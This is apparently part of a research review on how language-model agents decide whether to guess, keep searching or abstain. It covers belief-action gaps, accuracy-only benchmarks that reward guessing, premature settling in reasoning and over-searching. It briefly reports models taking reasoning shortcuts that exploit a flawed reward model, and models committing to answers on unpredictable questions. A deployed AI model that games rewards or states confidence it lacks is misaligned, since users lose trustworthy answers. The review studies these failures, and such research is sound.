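The main weakness of these comparisons is that the confidence figures and the actions came from separate conversations. Any noise in those figures lowers the correlation, even for a model that always acts on some internal estimate. Noise could explain many of the moderate correlations, but it less convincingly explains why some models repeatedly answered without searching at almost zero confidence.

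### When the action becomes fixed

A model's confidence may also come too late to affect its choice. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied how choices form during written reasoning. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, navigate a grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They cut its reasoning off at many points, made it choose a move at once, and recorded the probability it gave to each of the four directions. They counted the action as fixed from the point after which the most probable move never changed.

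Across 1,276 decisions, the model's action became fixed a median of 49% of the way through its reasoning. In 753 of them, the model explicitly stated a choice in its reasoning. Its preference had almost always settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens.

The probability of the move the model eventually made rose gradually, from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter, so the model didn't necessarily make up its mind in a single moment. Its preferred move changed six times on average before it settled on one, and the researchers can identify that point only in hindsight.

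The model seldom corrected its beliefs about the grid when its preferred move changed. Okcu and colleagues asked it six questions about its situation at various points. Of 682 changes in the preferred move, only 14 coincided with any answer going from right to wrong or wrong to right. In 161 cases the model switched from a good move to a bad one, and in 66 of these it still answered all six questions correctly. In three examples, the model reported that a wall blocked a direction and then moved in that direction anyway.

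If agents decide in a similar way whether to guess, a confidence figure requested at the end of the reasoning may reflect a choice the model has already made. However, the model in this experiment could see the whole grid and had to move every turn, so it never had to choose between guessing and gathering evidence. The result also comes from one small model and one layout.

The same experiment gives some reason to think that reasoning about confidence could help if it came early enough. When the researchers inserted a sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct, the preferred move switched every time if the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was 0.95 or above. Okcu and colleagues also estimated how much value the model lost by not choosing the best move given its apparent beliefs. This loss fell from 0.47 when the model had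 to act without reasoning to 0.27 when it reasoned first.

### Market data and unpredictable questions

Besides confidence, the amount of professional-looking data in the prompt may influence whether a model answers. Aggarwal (2026) investigated this in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* by asking 12 models questions such as whether a share would close higher in ten trading days. The uncertainty is almost entirely aleatory, because short-term price movements are close to random and no search can reveal future prices.

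The prompt described the model as an analyst's assistant that could answer with a probability, search the web for information up to the present day, or tell the client that nobody could reliably predict the outcome. Aggarwal treated declining as the right choice and counted any answer as a commitment, whatever its probability.

On 40 market questions, the models committed to a guess 6.5% of the time when given only the question, 14.8% when also given two prices, and 54.0% when given a full panel of technical indicators (statistics calculated from past prices and trading volume). When the panel belonged to a different asset, the rate fell to 3.5%, so the models did detect plainly irrelevant data.

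The models made these guesses even though they could read the panels. In three further sets, on cryptocurrency, sport and weather, Aggarwal used the same kinds of panel to ask questions that the models could answer from the data, such as whether an indicator was above 42.6. The models answered all of these questions, with one error in 859 answers. In the same sets, they also committed to answers on the unpredictable questions more often as the amount of data grew, reaching rates between 35% and 56%. The weather result is the weakest of these, because the panel included a forecast of the chance of rain, and a model that repeated it may have answered sensibly.

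Aggarwal then tested whether the data had to be true. The models committed 37.6% of the time with a real panel, 36.8% with a panel in which every number came from another date, and 24.5% in the baseline. Aggarwal calls the baseline the condition without a panel, but he says it still showed a price, a recent price change and two indicators.

It is not very surprising that the models responded to real and fabricated panels in about the same way, since they had no way to tell them apart. Aggarwal made the false numbers consistent with one another and used dates after the models' training data ended. The increase over the baseline is more informative, because it shows that extra indicators made the models more likely to answer even though they were of no use.

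This effect varied greatly between models, and the average conceals that.

| Model | Short display | Real panel | Panel with false indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.2% | 62.5% | 70.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0% | 12.5% | 33.3% |

These three models account for most of the increase. Three others, including both OpenAI models, committed at least 88% of the time whatever they were shown. Four never committed, though one of those mostly gave unreadable output. Each model's rate also depended on the questions. In the three sets on cryptocurrency, sport and weather, Haiku never committed with a full panel, while Opus committed 86.1% of the time.

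Aggarwal also asked the models to classify each question before acting on it. With the full panel, they called the outcome irreducibly uncertain 90% of the time. Across the bare questions and those with the full panel, they committed on only 0.4% of those they had classified this way. The instruction to classify reduced commitment with the full panel from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an instruction of similar length to be thorough and diligent reduced it only to 47.6%. So the models could recognise an unpredictable question and hold back, but they often failed to do so unless the prompt made them consider whether it was predictable first. Separate requests may have helped the models in Wu and colleagues' experiment for the same reason.

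### What counts as a commitment?

Aggarwal's main result depends heavily on counting every answer as a commitment, so that a reply of "52%" counts the same as "90%". If only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50% count, the commitment rate with the full panel falls from 54.0% to 7.5%, so about six in seven of the commitments were close to even odds. Under this stricter count, the increase from the bare question is at most 7.5 percentage points, compared with 47.5 under the original count.

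Answering 52% to an unpredictable question is reasonable. It gives the client almost the same information as declining, and the prompt allowed a "probabilistic call" without stating any penalty for one. Waiting was no better, because no further evidence was available. Most of these answers were therefore not premature guesses in the sense of giving up a better option.

The models' answers were slightly worse than always saying 50%, with a Brier score of 0.281 against 0.250. When the models put the chance of a rise at 55 to 65%, prices rose only 35% of the time. But if price movements are close to random, no forecasting method can be reliably right or reliably wrong. The models usually agreed with one another and tended to follow recent trends, so a few weeks in which trends reversed could have produced this result.

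The study still provides some evidence of a belief-action gap. As the data increased from none to a full panel, the share of questions the models answered rose about eightfold, but the average distance of their stated probabilities from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 points. The change in belief is probably too small to explain the change in behaviour. The panels seem to have had more effect on whether the models thought they should answer than on what they believed the answer was.

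### Training a small model to decline

Aggarwal next tried to train Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, to decline when a question could not be answered. The training set had 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Half of the unanswerable cases included an impressive but useless panel. In matched cases the panel did settle the question, so the model could not succeed by declining whenever it saw a panel.

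The trained model committed to an answer on none of the original 40 market questions, regardless of the data supplied with them. With so few questions, the true rate of committing could still be as high as 9%. The model also learned more than a rule to decline every question about the future. In a separate test, it declined every question about a hidden present fact, such as the result of a die already thrown and covered, but none of the answerable questions about the future, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now would ring before the hour.

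The training was less successful in other ways. When the market questions came with two prices, the model asked for a web search on 27 of the 40, although no search could have helped. Aggarwal also tested eleven trained versions of the model with a prompt that asked for a decision and a probability but left no room for reasoning. Their accuracy on answerable questions fell from between 89% and 99% to between 46% and 78%.

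Under that prompt, the seven versions trained on the full training set still rarely answered unanswerable questions, though they often asked for useless searches instead of declining. The other four versions had 24 sports questions removed from their training. One of them answered all 48 unanswerable questions about cryptocurrency and the weather, giving probabilities that were on average 18.5 points from 50%. The prompts also came with different questions, so the lack of room for reasoning may not be the whole explanation.

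Training also made the model's confidence less useful. Every answer in the training set had a probability of either 90% or 10%. Under the restrictive prompt, the seven versions were 84% confident on average but right only 57% of the time. A model can therefore learn when to decline without learning how confident to be in the answers it gives.

### Evidence that confidence drives abstention

In September 2026, news reports such as Heute.at's *KI hat jetzt Selbstzweifel* ("AI now has self-doubt") described research that seems to contradict these findings. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, report the research in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They first gave models 1,000 multiple-choice trivia questions without an option to abstain, and measured the models' confidence from token probabilities. They then repeated the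 questions with an option to abstain. If confidence governs abstention, the models should decline the questions they were less confident about the first time.

GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its earlier confidence predicted which ones far better than the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily relevant information could be found. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, measured after the researchers rescaled its raw token probabilities, which were far too high, to match accuracy. Results were similar for Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek and Qwen. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B but excluded it because it abstained only 4% of the time, so the finding covers only models that abstained fairly often.

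GPT-4o's threshold was also very soft. According to the fitted curve, it would still answer about 27% of the time at 57% confidence and still abstain about 27% of the time at 97%. As a result, abstaining on more than half the questions raised its accuracy only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones well on a separate set of questions, with an AUROC of 0.90. If that figure also held for the main set, at least 81% of its answers would have been right had it answered only the 43% of questions it was most confident about. GPT-4o therefore used only part of the information in its confidence when deciding whether to answer.

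To test whether low confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues measured the average difference in Gemma's internal activity between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while Gemma worked on 500 new questions. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time when they pushed its activity furthest toward low confidence, and 7.0% when they pushed it furthest toward high confidence. The researchers attributed about two thirds of this change to a shift in confidence and about a quarter to a change in how Gemma turned confidence into a decision.

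The effect is large, but the experiment doesn't fully separate confidence from readiness to answer. The researchers defined high-confidence questions as those on which the probability of the best answer most exceeded the probability of abstaining. The difference they extracted therefore included Gemma's tendency to abstain, and adding or subtracting it might change abstention even if confidence played no part. The estimate of two thirds has the same problem, because the measured shift in confidence includes the change in the probability of abstaining.

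These results and the belief-action gap can both hold if a model's decision depends partly on an internal estimate of confidence that its reports capture poorly. In support of this, Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence and token probabilities each helped predict abstention, and that Gemma's internal activity contained information about confidence that neither measure captured. A model could then appear to ignore its stated confidence while acting on a related internal estimate.

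How readily a model abstains also depends on the prompt. GPT-4o abstained on more than half of the questions in Kumaran and colleagues' test, but on no more than 7% in Wu and colleagues' test, even when answering could only lose points. The tests used different questions, and Wu and colleagues let the model reason before it answered, while Kumaran and colleagues required a single-digit reply. Kumaran and colleagues also warned the model that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Every question did have a correct answer, so GPT-4o may sometimes have abstained because it believed the warning.

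In their last experiment, Kumaran and colleagues stated an explicit confidence threshold in the prompt, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The models generally abstained more often as the threshold rose and as their own confidence fell, as instructed. But the prompt that worked for the other three models barely affected Gemma, which abstained less than 5% of the time at thresholds below 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the instruction and kept the one that worked best. At a threshold of 100%, Gemma should have abstained every time, but with seven of the paraphrases it still answered at least a fifth of the questions.

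## Where does the readiness to guess come from?

Models may guess readily because training rewards them for answering, whatever their confidence. During a task, a model may also settle on an answer early, keep it because it has already written it down, or test it in ways that could not prove it wrong. Researchers have tested several of these explanations only on single questions, so it's uncertain how well they apply to an agent that could have gathered more evidence.

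### Tests that score only accuracy

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because training and evaluation reward guessing more than admitting uncertainty. Many benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". The penalty L in the break-even formula is then zero, so the threshold is also zero and any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile.

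Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each. A model knows 60 answers and has no idea about the other 40. If it guesses at those 40, it gets about 10 right and scores 70, with 30 wrong answers. If it abstains, it scores 60 with no wrong answers. A developer who compares the two policies on accuracy will prefer the one that guesses. If each wrong answer lost a point, guessing would score 40 and abstaining would still score 60.

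Kalai and colleagues also treat models' false statements as ordinary classification errors, which arise when a model cannot distinguish a false statement from a true one. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of their paper, adds that no model will be right about everything, because some questions are unanswerable. But a model can avoid false answers by abstaining when it is uncertain.

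Kalai and colleagues, whose argument also appeared in *Nature* in 2026, want benchmarks to stop rewarding guesses. Under their "open rubric" proposal, benchmark designers would tell the model how they score right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Wang and colleagues did much the same in their experiment with stated penalties, and the models still answered almost every question, so stating the scores isn't enough for existing models. But they didn't test models trained to do well on such benchmarks, and the proposal would have most of its effect through that training.

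Overconfidence is a harder problem for the proposal, because an overconfident model loses points even when it uses the stated scores to decide when to guess. Someone also has to choose the penalty, and a model trained with one penalty may not adjust when the stakes change. A benchmark could make that less likely by varying the penalty from question to question.

The scoring argument shows that guessing raises the expected score on many tests, but not how much of current models' guessing comes from those tests. It is also a better explanation for guessing instead of giving up than for guessing too early. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of being right now and would have an 80% chance after one more search. If only accuracy counts, the expected score is 0.5 points for guessing now and 0.8 for searching first, so the agent should search, and guess only once it has nothing left to look up.

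Accuracy-only scoring could therefore explain why models chose an answer to medical questions with no correct option. It doesn't explain why GLM-4.6V named a digit after fewer than three of its 36 steps, since waiting would probably have raised its accuracy. Training could favour early guesses if it also penalised long runs. A model might also learn to answer immediately by training on single questions, where it has nothing to wait for, and carry the habit over to longer tasks. Both explanations are plausible, but the scoring argument doesn't directly support either.

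### Training on human preferences

Developers often train language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people will prefer. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives confident answers higher scores whether or not they are right, the language model will learn to sound sure.

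*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024) found that the reward models it tested tended to prefer responses that stated high confidence, regardless of quality. This is evidence about what models say in single replies. Since stated confidence often has little influence on whether a model guesses, a model could learn to report 95% instead of 80% without guessing any earlier.

Later work suggests preference training may also have the opposite effect. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found that models lost too much confidence when another model disagreed with them, and suggested that training on human preferences may have made the models too deferential. If so, the same kind of training could make a model sound too sure of an answer until someone objects, then drop it too readily. But the study didn't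 compare models with and without this training, so the training's role in the results is a conjecture.

### Settling on an answer before the reasoning ends

A model may also settle on an answer long before it finishes reasoning, and use the rest of the reasoning to justify it. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, looked for this in two open models with 32 billion parameters. They cut each piece of written reasoning at eleven points, from the beginning to the end. At each point they made the model answer immediately, several times, and recorded how often its answer matched the one it gave after the full reasoning.

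If this agreement rose steadily, the reasoning probably helped produce the answer. If it showed little upward trend, typically because it was high from the start, Gai and colleagues called the model prematurely confident. Another model, o3-mini, then checked the reasoning for flaws such as contradictions and unsupported claims.

| Questions | Flaws per answer when confidence was premature | Flaws per answer when confidence rose gradually |
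|---|---|---|
| Common sense (CSQA) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| Legal reasoning (LSAT) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| Multi-step reasoning (MuSR) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

Prematurely confident cases had more flaws on all four sets, though the difference was only about 10% on two of them. Wrong answers don't fully account for the difference. Among correct answers to the common-sense questions, the checker found flaws in 12.5% of the prematurely confident cases and 3.7% of the others, based on a slightly different cut-off.

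The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the model's own reasoning, but the checker may have misjudged some of these. In the paper's example, the model is asked which ideas a man called James might not like. It reasons that he would probably favour a "control model" and then chooses a different option, "manual". Gai and colleagues call this a contradiction, but rejecting an option James would favour makes sense when the question is about what he would dislike, at least judging by the part of the reasoning they quote.

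An early answer isn't necessarily premature either, since a model may be able to answer an easy question correctly before it writes any reasoning. The measure also depends on the trend in agreement, not its level, so a model whose agreement climbs steadily from 95% to 99% counts as gradually confident even though it had nearly settled on an answer at the start.

Gai and colleagues also have evidence that training can produce early settling. They trained a small model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 936 from 467, 55 and 524. The training rewarded correct final answers, and some versions of the model stopped writing out their reasoning and just gave an equation. When they asked one of these versions to explain its thinking, it solved 59% of 100 puzzles and its reasoning had 169 flaws. A version that normally wrote out its reasoning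 solved 98%, with 2 flaws.

They propose that reinforcement learning can only strengthen reasoning that the model already produces. On hard problems, a model rarely reasons its way gradually to the right answer, so training has little of that behaviour to reward. Their measurements on Countdown fit this account but could have another explanation. For that task, they compared the model's early answers with the correct answer rather than the model's final answer. A model that is wrong throughout therefore gets the same score as one that is right throughout, because neither improves. Some of the apparent early settling on hard puzzles may just be failure to solve them.

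Reinforcement learning may not be the only source. Among Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the larger ones showed premature confidence on chemistry questions more often before any such training. But larger models also contain more chemistry knowledge, so they may simply have been able to answer more of the questions immediately.

*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) found a similar pattern by measuring a model's confidence in its final answer after each reasoning step. Confidence tended to be high early when the model relied on a shortcut, and rose more gradually when the reasoning was faithful. But one way of estimating confidence was unreliable for detecting shortcuts that exploited a flawed reward model, whose preferred answer might not be the correct one.

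These results concern models that answer a single question by reasoning. The closest result for an agent is that gpt-oss-20b usually fixed its next move on the grid about halfway through its reasoning, but it could already see everything it needed. An agent that settles early on a belief about the answer might still run the searches that would correct it. To show that early settling causes premature guesses, researchers would have to find that agents that settle early also stop gathering evidence sooner than they should.

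### When repeated runs become alike

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs that agents searching for evidence settle early on a course. They gave Llama-3.1-70B 100 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions answered by looking things up, and ran the agent ten times on each. At each step, they recorded the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and measured how similar it was across the ten runs of a question. They reasoned that runs that had settled on the same course should have similar hidden states.

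Questions with more similar hidden states at the fourth step also had less variation in the number of steps per run. The correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounted for about 12% of the variance between questions in this measure. Mehta and Datta found this step and model layer by searching 55 combinations, but the result held after correction for that search. The same association appeared in two other models and, more strongly, on a second set of questions.

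The retrieved text explains much of the link between hidden states and stable behaviour. Runs that retrieve the same documents will have similar hidden states, because the model is processing similar text, and will probably proceed in similar ways. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted stable behaviour better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63. Once Mehta and Datta took the full text into account, the hidden states had no detectable association with stability.

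Similar hidden states also didn't mean the agent was right. On 62 questions the agent was right in at least eight runs out of ten, and the average similarity of its hidden states was 0.90, where 1 means they point in the same direction. On another 21 questions it was nearly always wrong but mostly gave the same wrong answer, and the average was 0.93. The association with stable behaviour came entirely from the easy questions, where the correlation was −0.57, compared with −0.02 on the hard ones.

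In a further experiment, Mehta and Datta told the agent at its third step to commit to a reasoning strategy. The length of its runs varied 28% less than when it received a meaningless instruction of the same length, but the meaningless instruction had made the runs more erratic. Compared with no added instruction, the instruction to commit made no statistically significant difference to the variation. Accuracy was 91% with the instruction and 92% without it.

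The hidden states can therefore help predict whether repeated runs will behave alike, but not whether the agent has settled on an answer too soon. Runs should become alike when the evidence is decisive, but they also become alike when every run finds the same misleading page. Mehta and Datta acknowledge this limit, despite their paper's title.

### Keeping an answer that is already on the page

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether seeing its own earlier answer makes a model stick to it. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, chose between two latitudes for a city. The researchers then told it that another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had agreed, disagreed or given no visible answer, and asked for a final choice. They had invented the other model and its advice. In half the conditions Gemma could see its first answer, and in the other half the letters "xx" replaced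 it.

Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. When the advice disagreed with its first answer, Gemma changed it 39.2% of the time if that answer was visible and 85.0% of the time if it was hidden. Gemma never changed a visible first answer when there was no advice.

Keeping an answer isn't always a mistake. The researchers sampled Gemma's replies with some randomness, so when it answers a close question again, it will sometimes switch for no reason, and seeing its first answer may prevent that. But seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence. With no advice and the first answer hidden, its confidence in that answer was almost exactly what the available information justified. Showing the answer gave it no new information, yet its confidence was then 21 percentage points too high.

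The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% of the time when it was hidden. In an easy test of which number was even, the researchers replaced Gemma's first answer with a wrong one, and Gemma corrected it 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying what it saw.

When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed its confidence, on average, about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, would justify. Supporting advice changed it about 1.1 times as much. When the answer was visible, seeing it made Gemma more confident than was justified. This partly offset the overreaction to disagreement, and Gemma ended up about 9 points too confident. A larger Gemma model, GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep their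 first answers when those were visible.

This bias could explain how a tentative guess becomes a final one, though not why an agent forms its first guess. An agent that becomes more confident just from rereading its own 70% guess could pass a threshold of 80% or 90% without any new evidence. A harness that requires a best answer every turn, as in Eleusis, might therefore encourage the early guesses it is meant to measure.

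Kumaran and colleagues used two-turn questions with no chance to gather evidence, so they didn't test whether a model sticks to its first answer while it explores. Gemini 3.7 Flash behaved similarly when exploring pictures, usually keeping a wrong digit it had written down. But it may have failed to notice the evidence against the digit, so the cause could be poor vision as much as attachment to its first answer.

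### Tests that can't prove the agent wrong

Even an agent that keeps gathering evidence can become too confident if it chooses uninformative tests. The psychologist Peter Wason studied this in people in 1960. He told them that 2, 4, 6 obeyed a secret rule and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three numbers. He then said whether each set obeyed the rule. Many people guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and tried sets such as 8, 10, 12. The answer was always yes, because the rule was "any three numbers in increasing order".

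Suppose a player starts with four rules that all fit 2, 4, 6 and seem equally likely: even numbers going up by two, any increasing numbers, numbers below ten, and numbers that add up to twelve. A yes to 8, 10, 12 eliminates the last two rules, so the player's confidence in "even numbers going up by two" should rise from 25% to 50%. A yes to 20, 22, 24 should leave it at 50%, because both remaining rules predict that answer. A player who treats each yes as further support will keep growing more certain without reason. Trying 1, 2, 3 would distinguish the two rules, since only "any increasing numbers" allows it.

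*Failing to Falsify* recounts that 6 of Wason's 29 participants got the rule right on their first announcement. Those six had tried 1.79 sets that contradicted their current idea for every set that fitted it, compared with 0.24 among participants whose first announcement was wrong.

But trying cases that fit one's idea can be a good test, depending on how the idea relates to the true rule, as Klayman and Ha pointed out in 1987. If a player thinks the rule is "any increasing numbers" when it is really "even numbers going up by two", then 1, 2, 3 fits the player's idea but gets a no, which refutes it. Fitting cases can't refute an idea that is narrower than the rule, as in Wason's task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had this problem in Eleusis when it added needless conditions about spades and diamonds, because cards that met those conditions could never have shown that they were unnecessary.

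*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) contains 100 games of this kind, built from categories of words. A player might see "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", all vertebrates, when the hidden rule is "animals". It has up to 20 turns to test other sets of three items and is told to guess the rule once it is sufficiently confident. A wrong guess doesn't end the game. To discover that the rule is broader than vertebrates, the player must try something outside that category, such as three insects.

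The best of the 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the rule in 75% of games. Only 27% of its tests were cases that fitted its current idea of the rule. For models without extended reasoning, the share was 66% to 82%, and the most successful of them solved 41% of games. Across all 12 models, those with a higher share of fitting tests tended to succeed less often (rank correlation −0.78). After allowing for differences between models, Bertolazzi and colleagues estimated that the odds of success were about 60 times lower in a game with only fitting tests than in a game with none.

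Poor testing may not cause all of that difference. A player that never thinks of the broader category has little reason to test outside the narrow one, so a lack of ideas could cause it both to choose tests that fit its guess and to fail. The games also favour contrary tests by design, since the starting examples suggest a rule that is too narrow.

*Failing to Falsify* gives better evidence of cause and effect, because it changed how the models tested their ideas. Eleven models (counting a model with and without extended reasoning as two) each played 80 rounds of a version of Wason's number game. One added instruction told the model to pick a property of its last set of numbers and propose a set with the opposite property. Another told it to find two rules, one for the sets that fit and one for those that don't. The paper reports that such instructions raised the average success rate from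 42% to 56%.

Those averages match the results for the six models with extended reasoning, not for all eleven. The five without it averaged 19% at baseline, 25% when told to try opposites, and 13% when asked for two rules. Telling a model to seek contrary evidence therefore seems to help mainly when the model can work out what would count as contrary.

Testing habits also don't fully explain success. With extended reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B found the rule in 41% of rounds, up from 33%, even though it tried only 0.14 contrary cases for each fitting one, down from 0.50. It may have been better at thinking of possible rules or at interpreting the answers it received.

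These are results for agents, since the models chose their own tests over many turns. But the number game required a guess every turn with no penalty for a wrong one, and neither study's main measures include the model's confidence. The studies show that models often choose tests that can't expose their mistakes, which probably makes them worse at finding the rule. This may also make them commit too early, depending on how much confidence they gain from each uninformative "yes". Researchers could measure that by asking for a probability after every test and comparing the change with the one Bayes' rule predicts, as Kumaran and colleagues did with advice.

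## When do agents wait too long instead?

Some agents keep gathering evidence when they should guess. Louapre found that GPT 5.2 did this in Eleusis, holding back rules it had already worked out. In tests by Shao and colleagues, trained search agents had good evidence but never answered in 8.5% of runs, compared with 3.0% for the untrained model.

Long searches can also end in a wrong answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, mixed answerable questions with unanswerable ones, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, and varied o4-mini's search limit from 0 to 19. Its accuracy on the answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches, but it declined to answer fewer of the unanswerable ones as the limit rose. Across nine models, access to search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 56% to 69%, but the share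 of unanswerable questions they declined to answer fell from about 54% to 48%. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than half of that fall.

Training may encourage needless searching. *SAAS* (2026), a paper on training search agents, reports that redundant searches rose to about half of all search steps when reinforcement learning rewarded only the final answer. An extra search sometimes helps, and this kind of reward never penalizes it, so training does little to teach the model when to stop.

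### A search tool that stops working

Researchers can judge whether an agent should have stopped only if they know what another search would have found. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) made this possible in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* by controlling when a search tool failed. Their agents answered questions from HotpotQA, and each question had its own collection of ten paragraphs. An agent could take up to eight actions, each of which was a search, a keyword lookup or a final answer. When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph from another question's collection, which was almost always useless.

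The test had six versions. The tool always worked in one and never worked in another. In three more, it recovered after one, two or three failures respectively, and in the last it returned two real results and then failed permanently. An agent that gave up at the first bad result would do poorly when the tool recovered, while one that never gave up would run out of actions if the tool stayed broken. A wrong answer and no answer both scored zero, so guessing before running out could only help.

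After each result, the researchers asked the agent, in a temporary copy of the conversation, whether that result was useful or useless. They then checked whether a longer run of useless results made the agent more likely to answer. They compared only decisions made at the same step, because an agent that always stops at the sixth action will have seen more useless results by then, even if those results don't affect its decision. The comparison was between cases where the agent had judged every result so far useless and cases where it had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful, which made the current run shorter.

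Δ, the difference in how often the agent answered, is positive if longer runs of useless results make the agent stop. It is zero if the agent stops after a fixed number of steps or at the deadline. It can also be negative, since an agent that has found something useful has good reason to answer.

### Recognising useless results and searching anyway

Every model whose judgements the researchers recorded rated a failing tool's results useless 97 to 100% of the time. Yet after five such judgements in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Qwen3-8B answered 1 question out of 292, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1 out of 284. When the harness forced Haiku to answer at that point, it was right on 114 of the 284, or 40%.

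Agents may sometimes wait too long because they wrongly believe more searching would help. Qwen3-8B overestimated its chance of success if it continued. But Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering, a belief-action gap that led it to wait.

Some agents stopped too early on some questions and too late on others. When the tool never worked, Qwen2.5-7B answered 156 of 300 questions, usually at its second action, after a single useless result. But once it had judged five results in a row useless, it answered only 3 of 122 questions. With a broken tool, Search-R1, a model trained to search, answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and searched until it ran out of actions on 45%.

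The agents had some reason to continue, because the original prompt didn't mention the limit on actions or that an unanswered question counted as wrong, and it didn't explicitly allow answers from memory. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried adding this information to the prompt.

### What the prompts changed

The table shows how often Qwen3-8B answered correctly under several conditions, with Δ in the last column.

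| Condition | Tool never works | Tool recovers after three failures | Tool always works | Average of all six versions | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 1% | 50% | 60% | 45% | −0.06 |
| Permission to answer from memory | 20% | 37% | 59% | 42% | −0.32 |
| Permission and a stated limit | 20% | 47% | 58% | 46% | −0.20 |
| Rule enforced by the harness | 15% | 47% | 62% | 47% | +0.33 |
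| Stated limit and enforced rule | 27% | 45% | 58% | 48% | +0.20 |

Permission to answer from memory made Qwen3-8B stop earlier, whether or not stopping made sense. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, the model answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result. It gained 19 percentage points when the tool never worked but lost 13 when the tool recovered late, and its average fell. Permission hardly changed the behaviour of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B.

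The next prompt also stated the limit, counted down the remaining actions and warned that an unanswered question would count as wrong. The three small models then answered more often, but with a broken tool they gave 51 to 79% of their answers on the last action. When the researchers doubled the limit to 16 actions, the typical answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth. The models made about twice as many searches with a broken tool and were right no more often. Searches were free here, so waiting for the deadline lost nothing, but it would be wasteful if each search took money or time.

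Another prompt told the models to answer from memory after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed this rule, with a Δ of 0.09 and 0.08, compared with 0.37 and 0.33 when the harness enforced it. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B answered early regardless of their judgements. All four models scored lower than they did with enforcement. But for Qwen3-8B, the gap in scores nearly disappeared after the researchers let it correct replies where it had copied the placeholder word "answer" from the prompt.

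When the harness wrote the number of consecutive useless results into the conversation at every step, the small models still didn't stop in response to it, so the agents had not simply lost count.

A prompt can also raise an agent's score without making it respond to the evidence. When the researchers told Claude Haiku 4.5 that each search would deduct 0.05 points, it answered almost every question, and its Δ-like measure was close to zero. It was still right 66% of the time, compared with 61% under the enforced rule. Part of this difference may come from a formatting reminder that only the newer runs included.

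### Enforcing the rule

Under the enforced rule, the harness removed the search and lookup actions after five consecutive results that the agent had judged useless, so the agent could only answer. Average success rose by 3 to 10 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. The rule produces the positive Δ by design. The harness stopped searches at the same point when the limit doubled, which is more informative.

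The agents' judgements explain only part of the rise in scores. As a control, the researchers gave the rule random signals that were "useless" as often as the agent's own judgements had been in earlier tests. For Qwen2.5-7B, the real rule added 4.5 percentage points and the random version 3.4. The gains were 6.4 and 3.5 for Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.6 and 0.5 for Qwen3-8B. So for the first two models, most of the benefit came from making them answer at some point. A simple check for words shared between the question and the result worked about as well as the agents' judgements.

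The enforced rule can also cause premature guesses. A cut-off of five failures suited this test because the tool recovered after at most three failures or not at all. When the tool instead recovered after five, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success from 41% to 20% and Qwen3-32B's from 43% to 29%. Qwen3-8B's loss of about 21 percentage points was larger than its gain of about 15 when the tool was permanently broken. If every tool that had failed five times was either permanently broken or about to recover, the rule would help that model only when at least 59% of them were permanently broken.

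### Larger models and extended reasoning

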